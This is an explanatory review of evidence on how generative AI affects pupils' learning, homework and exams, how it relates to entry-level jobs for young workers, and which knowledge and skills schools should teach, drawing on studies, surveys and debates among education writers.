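In most trials, researchers choose the tool and often fix the study time. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, though chance could more easily explain the second result. The students had little reason to finish early, whereas a pupil at home can use AI to get the work done sooner.

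The most alarming evidence comes from pupils who chose their own tools. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county over 30 months. It compared changes in pupils' results after they started using AI with changes among pupils who never used it. After six months, users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores in high school and college entrance exams fell by a similar amount, though the full loss took about two years to appear.

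About four in five users finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that AI was doing the work. These users account for most of the loss. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams.

The study wasn't a randomised trial, so losing interest in school may have led some pupils both to start using AI and to do worse in exams. Pupils also reported for themselves when they started using AI. The loss is surprisingly large, at 1.4 standard deviations, or about half that when measured against the spread of marks in a single subject. If four-fifths of pupils lost that much, the county's results should have fallen sharply, and checking whether they did would be a good test of the finding.

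In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Rismanchian and colleagues compared two kinds of problem on an American maths platform: written problems, which pupils can easily paste into a chatbot, and graph-based problems, which are harder to enter. After ChatGPT appeared, older students spent less time on written problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of solving written problems fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have had a 60% chance of solving a problem would have about a 53% chance after such a fall. This comparison is more convincing than one between AI users and non-users, because a general decline in motivation should affect both kinds of problem.

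International data also show a difference between pupils who use AI to do their work and those who use it to help them learn. In the 2025 PISA round, 15-year-olds who never used a chatbot to draft assignments scored 509 in science, and those who did so almost daily scored 481, after the OECD accounted for home background. Pupils who used AI "to help me learn" once or twice a week scored 501, about the same as those who never did, who scored 499. But pupils who used a chatbot only once or twice a year scored below weekly users, according to Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn*. Using a chatbot once or twice a year can hardly lower a pupil's science score, so part of these gaps must reflect differences between the pupils themselves.

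### How good is the evidence on offloading?

Some of the most quoted studies are very small. In an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues with 55 participants, 83% of those who had written an essay with ChatGPT could not quote from it, compared with 11% of those who had used a search engine or no tool. Forgetting the wording of an essay does not mean that a person has lost the ability to write one.

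Contractor and Reyes found that students who had AI write for them submitted much better essays, but the advantage was gone a week later when they wrote without help. By their figures, this group had only about six students, who had chosen to work that way and so may have cared less about the topic from the start.

Few trials test what people remember after more than a week. In one that did, 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT and took a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group did worse, but it had spent only 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the other group. The result shows that AI can lead students to study less, but not that an hour of study with AI teaches less than an hour without it.

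There is good evidence that pupils who skip practice fail to learn what it would have taught them, but little evidence that offloading does lasting damage to their general ability to think. Liu and colleagues found in three experiments that people who had used AI gave up sooner on later tasks without it. But *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm when adults lost access to an AI assistant, and a modest lasting benefit for those with less education. Both findings cover only the period shortly after use.

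Pupils are poor judges of how AI affects their learning. Those who used the plain chatbot in Turkey did not think it had made them learn less. A school that evaluates an AI tool by asking pupils whether it helped could easily keep one that harms their learning.

### Would newer models change the results?

Most of these studies tested models that are now old. The Turkish pupils used GPT-4, the English note-takers GPT-3.5 and the American undergraduates GPT-4o. The classes in Sierra Leone used Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 3.0 Pro, which came out in November 2025.

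Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so the wrong answers that may have hurt the Turkish pupils should be rare, and the models' explanations should be more reliable. But a more accurate chatbot also does homework better, and pupils have less reason to check its answers. Graph problems offer less protection than they did, because a pupil can now photograph one and send it to a chatbot.

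The limited evidence suggests that better models alone make little difference to learning. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in learning between studies of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. In China, the estimated exam loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025. The tools were improving over that period, but Strömberg and colleagues think pupils or teachers were adapting. How pupils use AI will probably continue to matter more than which model they use, because they still have to do the practice themselves.

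### Homework, exams and school time

Teachers use homework to give pupils practice and to find out what they can do. AI has made homework much less useful for the second purpose. *Does AI stop children from learning?*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that in the Chinese data, the pupils with the highest homework scores are now more likely to do worse in exams. Teachers can therefore learn little from marks for unsupervised homework, and those marks reward pupils who let AI do the work.

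Schools could stop counting homework towards grades and start the next lesson with a short unaided test on similar problems. Pupils would again have a reason to practise, because copying wouldn't help them in the test. Without the test, some pupils might skip the ungraded homework.

Detection software can catch only some uses of AI. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, a leading detector flagged 86% of the text from students who had AI write for them, and under 1% when everyone wrote unaided a week later. But it cannot detect a pupil who gets the argument from a chatbot and writes it out in their own words. Asking pupils to explain their essays aloud would show more, though it would take up teachers' time.

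Schools need supervised exams without AI to test the skills that pupils must have themselves. They can also test how well pupils work with AI, but in a separate task with its own mark. A combined mark would hide the difference that the Turkish experiment revealed, because a pupil could get the same grade by understanding the material or by using a good chatbot.

No trial has established how much school time pupils should spend with AI. The successful classes in Sierra Leone used it for two maths periods a week and kept the other two for ordinary teaching, but the trial didn't compare this with any other split. Evidence is mixed for the popular rule that pupils should always try a task before they consult AI. German university students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor learned more than those who first had to read alone for ten minutes, and an American study found no learning benefit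 from requiring an attempt first. Teachers have better grounds for giving AI sessions a clear aim and testing pupils afterwards without AI.

This takes planning, and Susanna Loeb, one of the Stanford reviewers, advises districts that don't want to design their classwork and homework around AI tools not to use the tools, as Meltzer reports in *AI tools might help teachers. Students?* The share of time without AI also depends on which skills a school decides pupils must have themselves. It should probably be largest for younger children, who are still learning to read, write and calculate. In China, exam scores fell by 24% among AI users in lower secondary school and 17% among older users, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. New York City has banned AI tools for elementary and middle-school pupils, according to Digital Trends' *Students who use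 AI every day may be falling behind*.

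## What does the job market tell schools?

Young Americans are finding it harder to get a first job in the kinds of office work that AI does well. AI is probably part of the reason, but economists disagree about how much it contributes. Their figures cover only about four years, while today's five-year-olds will be at school until 2039.

### The missing office jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that supports retraining, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. It has about 31.9 million such jobs, rather than about 33.4 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers attribute the gap to employers hiring fewer people, rather than to layoffs.

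The size of the gap depends on which past trend is extended. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon gets twice as many missing jobs by extending the 1.9% annual growth of 2015 to 2019. Levanon also seems to count a larger group of jobs, since a shortfall of 3 million, or 8%, implies a trend of about 37 million. Both calculations assume that office work would have kept growing at its old pace.

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But besides AI, the researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

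The change in jobs for beginners is smaller than the headline suggests. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. If 20 in every 100 postings used to be for beginners, about 18 or 19 would be for beginners now. RAISE US also has a reason to emphasise problems that training could solve. AP's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026) reports that RAISE US started with more than $500 million for education and training, and that its partners include Microsoft and Anthropic.

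### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its data to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do and divides them into five groups.

For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 when ChatGPT appeared, there were about 89 in June 2026 in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI, and about 110 in the three least exposed. Since 89 is 19% less than 110, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the least exposed jobs. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by 6%, so the data don't show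 mass job losses.

Other researchers have looked for the same pattern elsewhere. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), by an economist at the US Census Bureau, uses government records. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that the credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs studied European job vacancies. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by Stanford economists, compares unemployment rates. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links surveys of Danish workers to official employment records.

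| Source | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tucker | US workers aged 22 to 24, by industry and state | Employment down 12% in the most exposed fifth, over the ten quarters after ChatGPT |
| IT-Online | Vacancies in France, Germany and Sweden, to the third quarter of 2026 | Growth 10–12% lower for each extra 10 points of exposure |
| SIEPR | US unemployment since 2022 | Up 0.77 points in the most exposed fifth of jobs, 0.85 in the least exposed |
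| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, 11 exposed occupations | No effect on earnings or hours larger than 2%, two years after ChatGPT |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The American unemployment figures classify people by their last job, so graduates who have never had a job are missing from both groups. The Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ends about two years after ChatGPT's release, and some of the American decline came later. But it found no effect on early-career jobs either, which is good evidence against a large, immediate effect everywhere. The content of Danish jobs did change. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard describe employers adding tasks such as checking AI's output.

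In France, vacancies fell about as much for people with more than four years' experience as for beginners. The drop could still hurt young people most, because a graduate needs a vacancy to start work, while an experienced accountant can stay in their current job when firms stop advertising new ones.

The most optimistic figure comes from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. Firms that adopted AI grew their workforce by 10.2% over the following two years, and their entry-level staff by even more, according to Semafor's *Debatable*. But growing firms have more money to spend on AI, so the growth may have come first.

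### How an exposure index works

An exposure index is based on which tasks a job involves and how well AI can do them (Chandar, 2026, *AI and Labor Market Trends*). The main index in the payroll study uses O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4 classified each task by whether a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without making the result worse. A task counts as 1 if the language model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

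In an invented example, an occupation has ten equally important tasks. A model could speed up four of them on its own and two more with extra software, but not the other four. The occupation's score is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0) ÷ 10, or 0.5.

That score measures time that AI could save, and employers decide what to do with that time, so it doesn't mean that half of the workers will lose their jobs. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes how a firm whose junior staff work faster can either employ fewer of them or keep them all and do more work. If cheaper audits attract more clients, an accountancy firm might even hire more staff. Chandar lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed occupations, and there's no reason to expect demand for all three to rise or fall together.

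AI can also make beginners more productive. In a large call centre, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average and by 30% among novices and less skilled staff, according to SIEPR. Yet in the payroll data, there are fewer young people in customer service since ChatGPT's release. One explanation is that a firm with a fixed number of calls needs fewer beginners when each one solves more problems.

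Some indices measure what people use AI for. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by occupation and by whether the user hands over the task or works on it with the AI. About 30% of workers, such as cooks and mechanics, have jobs with practically no recorded use, according to Digital Applied (2026). In the payroll study, young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but did not fall consistently in those where they work with the AI. Anthropic's data are more informative than a score for what AI could do, but they cover only one company's product and provide little evidence of how people will use later models.

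### Was it AI?

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. SIEPR cites two papers, including *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall between those two events, so ChatGPT cannot have caused the initial decline. Firms were also correcting their pandemic hiring, and remote work had made it harder to train beginners, which gave employers a reason to prefer experienced people.

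These explanations fit 2022 better than 2026. The gap for young workers kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computing jobs. Tucker estimates that interest rates explain at most a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment. SIEPR reports that after further adjustments to the payroll data, the decline isn't noticeable until 2024, by which time AI had become much more capable.

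Education is a harder problem for the AI explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 18 percentage points for young workers between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed. The gap fell to 9 points after they accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation. It fell to 8 when they also included interest rates and remote work, and this last result could plausibly be due to chance. The payroll data cannot show whether graduates are having a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, or whether AI is hurting them because it can do the work they studied for. If AI is hurting them, adjusting for the share of graduates removes part of its effect.

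Hiring is also weak across the American economy, which hurts anyone looking for a first job. In *Class of 2026*, EPI regards this as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. In *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, St. Louis Fed economists tested five possible causes and linked about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive. That would mean employers are asking more of beginners rather than replacing them.

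AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some American occupations since about 2024. It could account for a small part of the 19% gap or most of it.

### Three views of the longer run

Many economists expect new jobs to replace old ones, as they did after steam, electricity and computers. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimates that the US could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, with much of the growth in healthcare, construction and management. About 11 million people might have to change occupation, and only one worker in seven could do so with little or no retraining. History is the best argument that new jobs will replace old ones, but earlier machines could not do most of the new jobs that followed them, and a sufficiently capable AI might.

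Others expect people to keep the work where human presence matters, such as care, teaching and hospitality. Some customers will want a person even if a machine is just as good, as Japanese respondents did when surveys asked about raising children. Ageing populations also need more care. Indeed Hiring Lab projects that the American labour force will shrink by 5.9 million by 2032, and that AI will be least able to help in the sectors that lose the most workers. However, some jobs may be safe today only because robots are clumsy, and robots could improve. Families who prefer a human carer may also be unable to afford one, and wages could fall if many former office workers apply for these jobs. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services.

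The third possibility is that AI does most paid work. Displaced workers can move to new jobs only if employers still prefer people for them, and machines that did every task better and more cheaply would take those jobs too. The median AI researcher puts the chance that such machines will be possible by 2042 at 50%. Some work might remain for people even then, because computing power is limited and firms would use it where it earns most, but that work might not pay a living wage. Little in today's data suggests that AI is close to doing most paid work. In US Census data cited by SIEPR, only 5% of firms report any effect of AI on their employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses.

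Of the three views, the first has the most evidence behind it for the next five years. The employment data cannot rule out any of them for 2039.

### The record of career advice

"Learn to code" is the best-known recent career advice, and England built part of its national curriculum around programming. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows*, describes a steep fall in entry-level openings for computer science graduates in New York City. But telling pupils to avoid programming could be equally mistaken, because by July 2026 American job postings for software developers had been growing faster than those for other occupations for a year, according to SIEPR.

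Warnings about jobs have also been wrong. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Ten years later, American hospitals offered a record 1,478 training places in radiology, according to *crux research graph*, an anonymous web page. By then, Hinton had conceded that his prediction was too broad. AI did learn to read many scans, but a radiologist still signs the report and is legally responsible for it.

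The advice to get a degree was already unreliable before ChatGPT. A year after graduating, half of Americans who finished their degrees between 2012 and 2021 were in jobs that did not require them, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center analysis reported by The Washington Times (2026). Nearly three-quarters of the graduates in such jobs were still in them after ten years, though the analysis can have followed only the earliest graduates for that long. These figures don't show that the graduates would have done better without a degree. Georgetown CEW's *The US Economy Needs 5.25 Million Additional Workers* (2025) forecast a shortage of educated workers by 2032, mainly because so many will retire. A year later, new graduates were facing their hardest job market in years.

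People remember spectacular mistakes better than sound advice, so these cases probably make career advice look worse than it is. They still show that an adviser can misjudge what AI will be able to do, as with coding, or be roughly right about that but wrong about how it will affect jobs, as with radiology.

### Five, ten and thirteen years ahead

Monthly figures on AI and jobs vary too much for schools to plan around. American employers blamed AI for 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). In Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), the gap in job postings between the occupations most and least exposed to AI narrowed from 40% in July to 29% in September.

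The yearly evidence suggests that pupils who enter work in five years will find it difficult to get a first job in many kinds of office work, and that experience will help. Schools can respond without knowing whether AI or interest rates are the cause, because work placements help beginners in either case. Finding enough placements is difficult. Colorado wants every high-school graduate to have a work placement, college credits or an industry credential by 2029, but demand for work-based learning there already far exceeds supply, according to *Breaking the Bottleneck* (Leiden, Kiernan and Artze-Vega, 2026).

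Current employment data give only a weak hint about the job market in ten years. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young people's employment has fallen in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in those that rely on practice. This pattern is consistent with AI trained mainly on text, but it may not hold in 2036, when AI could learn far more from watching people work.

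The employment figures are no basis for choosing between occupations for a five-year-old. A student who began a four-year degree in September 2022 did so two months before ChatGPT appeared and graduated into the 19% gap. A career chosen now for a five-year-old would have to remain a good choice for more than three times as long.

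## Which knowledge and skills should schools teach?

Schools can't choose what to teach by predicting which jobs will exist in 2039. Some writers on education conclude that schools should keep the traditional subjects, while others think AI has already made much of their content unnecessary. The two groups disagree about what schooling is for, and about the evidence on whether pupils can learn to think well in general and whether people notice AI's mistakes in subjects they know little about.

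### The case for changing nothing

In *AI Changes NOTHING About What Students Need to Learn*, an essay for the American journal Education Next, Frederick Hess argues that AI gives schools no reason to change what they teach. He says pupils should still learn Euclidean geometry, Civil War battles and the periodic table, and still dissect animals. He has no objection to critical thinking or communication, but he says pupils need something to think and communicate about, and that history and science lessons already offer plenty of practice in both.

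Hess also thinks AI is most useful to people who already know a lot, because they can ask it good questions, spot its mistakes and recognise a promising idea. Someone using AI to help plan a crewed mission to Mars, for example, would need to know about orbits and the strength of materials to ask the right questions.

Past attempts to identify the skills of the future went badly. In 1989, Arnold Packer, a former US labour official, thought it silly that pupils still dissected frogs, and praised a programme that taught them about photocopiers and fax machines. In 2000, a federal commission named computer programming as one of the three "hottest" jobs in information technology. According to Hess, the number of programming jobs fell by 60% between 2001 and 2019.

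This record is a good reason not to build lessons around a product or an occupation, but a weaker reason to keep all existing content, because the belief that old content will stay useful is also a forecast. Schools once taught every mathematics pupil to use logarithm tables, and few people think they should do so now. Hess gives no method for deciding which old content to keep, and he admits he has no long-term data showing that graduates with more academic knowledge did better.

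### Basics, plus a third of the time on AI

Daniel Susskind, the economist who criticised England's coding lessons, published *What Should My Children Do?* in September 2026. In the CNN interview carried by KSL, he says schools should get back to literacy, numeracy and critical thinking, because every advanced skill builds on them. He calls this a "no-regret strategy", meaning one that is useful whatever happens. In La Nación's *La advertencia de un experto de Oxford*, he says creativity, judgement or empathy may turn out to matter most, but nobody can know.

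Susskind also wants schools, universities and employers to spend about a third of their teaching time on how to use AI. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Preparing for an AI Economy (with Daniel Susskind)*, recorded before the book came out, he says this should cover AI's history, errors and ethics as well as how to write prompts. Pupils should also learn to set AI aside. Penguin Random House's summary of the book, *What Should My Children Do?*, lists attention among the skills schools should train.

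A third of lesson time would be more than eight hours a week in a school that teaches 25, while Beijing requires eight hours of AI lessons a year. But Susskind wants to spread the time across all subjects, so a history lesson in which pupils question an AI about the causes of a war would count. He bases the figure on his experience of teaching economics at Oxford, where he spent a third of first-year students' time on the mathematics they would later use throughout the subject. AI may take much less time to learn than mathematics, though, and companies keep making their products easier to use, so some lessons on technique could soon be pointless.

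### What happened with calculators

Susskind takes his plan from Wilfred Cockcroft, who chaired an official inquiry into mathematics teaching in England and Wales. Many parents and employers feared that children with calculators would never learn arithmetic. Susskind summarises Cockcroft's answer as "teach both, test both".

Cockcroft (1982) wanted pupils tested both with and without calculators. The inquiry told exam boards to assume that every candidate would have a calculator by 1985, but suggested banning calculators from certain papers so that pupils would still do straightforward calculations themselves. Its chapter on calculators does not set out how to divide lesson time. The inquiry also removed content, since pupils no longer needed to practise long division on paper and calculators were to replace logarithm tables. Pupils still had to know their number facts up to 10 × 10, and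 most secondary pupils were expected to multiply by whole numbers up to 100 without help.

The evidence on how calculators affected arithmetic is mixed but not alarming. American studies available to the Cockcroft inquiry had found no harm to basic calculation. In *The effective use of calculators in the teaching of numeracy*, Jones and Tanner (1998) described British standards as poor, but not significantly different from those before calculators. A contributor to Tes' *Calculating maths advances* cites national surveys in which 11- and 15-year-olds generally got worse at number work between 1982 and 1987. The contributor blames schools for neglecting the mental arithmetic that Cockcroft had recommended, and the surveys cannot show whether calculators played a part.

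*Use of Calculators* (Cavanagh, 2008) reports an American study in which calculators made no difference to elementary pupils who had a solid grasp of multiplication, but had a negative effect on those who struggled with it. This supports Susskind's emphasis on basics, at least for arithmetic, and suggests that it matters when pupils use calculators.

Cockcroft was relaxed about calculators because pupils still had to understand a problem to decide whether to add, multiply or divide. But an AI system can read the problem, choose the method and explain the answer, so a pupil using a chatbot may do none of the thinking. Lessons without AI therefore need more protection than lessons without calculators did.

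### The OECD's questions, and the case for breadth

The OECD has proposed a way to decide which parts of a curriculum should shrink, grow or appear for the first time. The OECD's *What should teachers teach and students learn in a future of powerful AI?* asks what fundamental changes, if any, AI makes to the goals of schooling, and then:

- which knowledge, skills and attitudes AI might soon match
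- which of these people should learn anyway, and why
- what people may newly need to learn
- how the content, its order and pupils' experiences in class should change

Cockcroft had already answered similar questions about calculators. The last column gives possible answers for AI in secondary mathematics.

| | Calculators, according to Cockcroft | AI, possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks | Long division on paper, logarithm tables | Long algebraic calculations by hand |
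| Stays, although a machine can do it | Number facts, simple mental and written arithmetic | The same, plus basic algebra and reading graphs |
| Grows | Estimating answers; decimals and negative numbers at a younger age | Stating a problem precisely; testing an answer on a simple case |
| Appears | Habits that catch mistakes, such as entering numbers in a different order | Deciding which parts of a task to give to AI |

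In September 2024, the OECD and the US National Academies tried out the questions on seven American experts in science education. They asked the experts to imagine AI that reasons about science better than any specialist, in a world where robots are still clumsy and most people still have jobs. The experts concluded that schools might need no new goals but should rebalance the existing ones, putting less effort into preparing future scientists and more into educating "competent outsiders", people who can follow and question scientific claims without being specialists.

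The experts also thought that how pupils learn science may matter more than which science they learn. A teacher could introduce sound waves by asking how traffic noise reaches the pupils' homes and which materials would block it, rather than by showing them sugar jumping on a sheet of plastic. The experts wanted more teaching of probability and of how the parts of a system affect one another, and fewer compulsory topics.

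Charles Fadel, who wants authorities to start planning for AGI now, also favours breadth, adaptability and agency (the ability to set goals and act on them). Eton College's *Future Proofed or Left Behind* (2026) recommends making critical thinking, creativity, adaptability and interpersonal skills more visible in curriculum design and assessment. The argument for this approach is that people may have to change occupation several times, or live without one, and will need to learn unfamiliar things without a teacher to direct them.

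The support for it is weaker than the list of supporters suggests. According to the OECD, the seven experts already wanted more emphasis on curiosity and understanding before they considered AI, so their agreement is weak evidence about how schools should respond to AI. Some of them also doubted that AI could ever produce an original scientific theory, and they might answer differently after the mathematical proofs of 2026. Eton's list consists of skills that pupils expect to last, but pupils have no special knowledge of which skills will. Interpersonal skills also don't guarantee a good living. Susskind told Klein (2021), in *What's the Purpose of K-12 Education in the Age of Automation?*, that many of the tasks hardest to automate involve dealing with people, and that many of these belong to badly paid jobs such as waiting tables.

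### The case for making most content optional

Others think schools should teach far less academic content. Hess quotes Howard Gardner, a Harvard psychologist, who predicts that by 2050 children will need only a few years of reading, writing, arithmetic and a little coding. Gardner says machines will do most intellectual tasks so well that "whether we do them as humans will be optional". The economist Tyler Cowen says the current curriculum is already "radically obsolete". Sam Altman of OpenAI advises students to become deeply familiar with AI tools.

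Hess chose these remarks to attack them, and they are too short to show how Gardner or Cowen would answer objections. But the argument behind them is serious. The time pupils spend learning things they will never use could go to music, sport, a business or a subject they love. Cockcroft used similar reasoning about long division, and few people now think the inquiry was wrong. If AI can explain the periodic table on demand and at the right level, an adult may only need to know that the table exists.

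A government official at the OECD workshop asked whether schools still need to teach reading as usual when AI can summarise and explain any text. Gardner would keep reading in the curriculum, at least for a few years. Someone who cannot read the original text has no way to check whether the summary is fair.

Gardner and Cowen also make claims about different times. Gardner could be right about 2050 even if Cowen is wrong about 2026, because today's pupils will spend many years with AI that is less capable than Gardner expects it to be by 2050.

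### Does critical thinking carry over between subjects?

Almost everybody in this dispute values critical thinking, but they disagree about whether schools can teach it separately. Psychologists call it "transfer" when people apply something learned in one setting to another. If critical thinking transferred easily, a good course in it would help a pupil judge a vaccine trial, a medieval chronicle and a loan offer, and schools could cut a lot of content.

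In experiments published in 1980, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed why this is difficult. They asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. Only about one person in ten solved the problem without the story, and about three in ten did after reading it. Most succeeded once the experimenters told them that the story might help, so they had learned the idea but hadn't noticed that it applied.

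Teaching critical thinking still does some good. A 2015 meta-analysis by Philip Abrami and colleagues found that such teaching raised scores on general tests of critical thinking by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. But a higher score doesn't show that the pupil will use the skill months later in a chemistry lesson or at a bank.

The research supports Hess's view that critical thinking cannot replace subjects, but it also creates a problem for him, because knowledge transfers no more easily than thinking skills do. Memorising the battles of the Civil War does not make a pupil better at judging a claim about vaccines. Schools have good reason to teach reasoning within subjects and to point out when the same idea appears in several, as the OECD's experts also recommend. They also have reason to choose content from areas where most adults have to make judgements, such as health, money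 and politics.

### Can people without knowledge catch AI's mistakes?

Hess and Susskind both argue that pupils need knowledge to notice when AI is wrong. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested this with an introductory statistics chatbot programmed to make certain factual errors. The 177 participants, students and other adults, could use an online textbook and a search engine. They could also press a button to report mistakes, and received a small payment for doing so. Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

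People who encountered the chatbot's errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for people whose chatbot made no errors. The errors did more harm to people who knew less about statistics beforehand. Some had checked the chatbot's answers only against what they already knew, which works poorly for beginners.

Engineering students did much better in a small study at Duke University. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 students four physics solutions by GPT-5.1, two of which were wrong. The students rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time. They also rejected 21% of the correct ones, so part of their success came from being suspicious in general.

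Knowledge probably explains some of the difference, since the engineers had taken courses on the topics. But their task was also easier, because Deutsch and Oca asked them directly whether each solution was correct, and half were wrong. The statistics learners had to become suspicious without prompting while they were trying to learn. Comparisons of people doing the same task provide better evidence. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of people who took a test with an AI assistant, experts were more likely than novices to recognise and ignore its false statements. Experts mainly used the assistant to check their own answers, while novices often pasted in the question.

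Expertise does not guarantee that someone will catch an AI's mistakes. *EduPanel* (2026) describes experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong, and the experts caught 44% of these errors. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest.

Experience with AI doesn't replace knowledge of the subject either. The engineers who used AI more often were worse at judging its solutions, though this may be because weaker students use it more. In the statistics study, however, people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. These conflicting results are a poor basis for spending a third of school time on AI if the main aim is to teach students to catch its mistakes. Asking the AI the same question again may not reveal a mistake, since GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answer to some physics questions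 in all 100 attempts.

AI's errors are also becoming rarer, which makes each one harder to notice. In the British tutoring trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the AI made five factual errors in 3,617 messages, or about one in 720. A pupil who read 30 such messages every school day would meet an error about once in five weeks. At the 15% detection rate from the statistics study, the pupil would notice about one error a year, and few people stay alert for something that rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images resembling luggage scans for a type of object. They missed 7% of these objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

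Better AI still leaves people with fewer false beliefs. A pupil who catches 15 of 100 wrong answers in every 1,000 will believe the other 85, but if only one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a pupil who catches no errors will believe just one. For everyday questions, the argument that pupils need knowledge to catch mistakes will weaken as AI improves, and Gardner's view will look more reasonable. The argument will weaken less where a single mistake can ruin somebody, as in medicine or law. An accurate answer can also leave out something important, or address a question the person should not have been asking.

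### A mathematics unit for a fourteen-year-old

A timetable makes the differences between these views easier to see. In an invented example, a class of fourteen-year-olds has six lessons on linear equations. Pupils have to find the monthly use at which two electricity tariffs cost the same. One tariff is £10 a month plus 25p per unit, and the other is 30p per unit with no monthly charge. The equation is 10 + 0.25x = 0.30x, so x is 200 units.

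| View | The six lessons | The test |
|---|---|---|
| Hess | Algebra and graphs without AI | New equations, solved by hand |
| Susskind | Four lessons of algebra without AI, then two in which pupils use AI to compare dozens of real tariffs | One paper without AI and one with it |
| Fadel and the OECD's experts | Pupils ask why neighbours pay different amounts for electricity, choose what to investigate and learn algebra on the way | An explanation of their findings |
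| Gardner and Cowen | One lesson on what the question means, with AI doing the algebra, then five on a project of the pupil's choice | None in algebra unless the pupil wants one |

Suppose the AI wrongly answers 20 units. A family that used 150 units a month and believed this answer would choose the tariff with the monthly charge and pay £47.50 instead of £45. A pupil can find the mistake by calculating the cost of 20 units on each tariff, which gives £15 and £6. That takes some multiplication and an understanding of what "cost the same" means, but not the ability to solve the equation. The need to check AI therefore justifies less algebra than Hess would teach.

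Pupils also need algebra for almost all later mathematics, and nobody knows which fourteen-year-olds will go on to study more. This is the main weakness of the optional approach, because a pupil who drops algebra for a project has also dropped physics and engineering, probably without realising it. With the investigation, the risk is that pupils become interested in electricity prices but never meet the cases their question didn't require, such as equations with no solution.

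Susskind's version fits the evidence best, because pupils practise alone and the paper they sit without AI shows whether they learned anything. But it works only if the class uses the two AI lessons for problems it couldn't otherwise attempt. If pupils only had the AI redo the exercises from the first four lessons, Hess would be right to want the time back.

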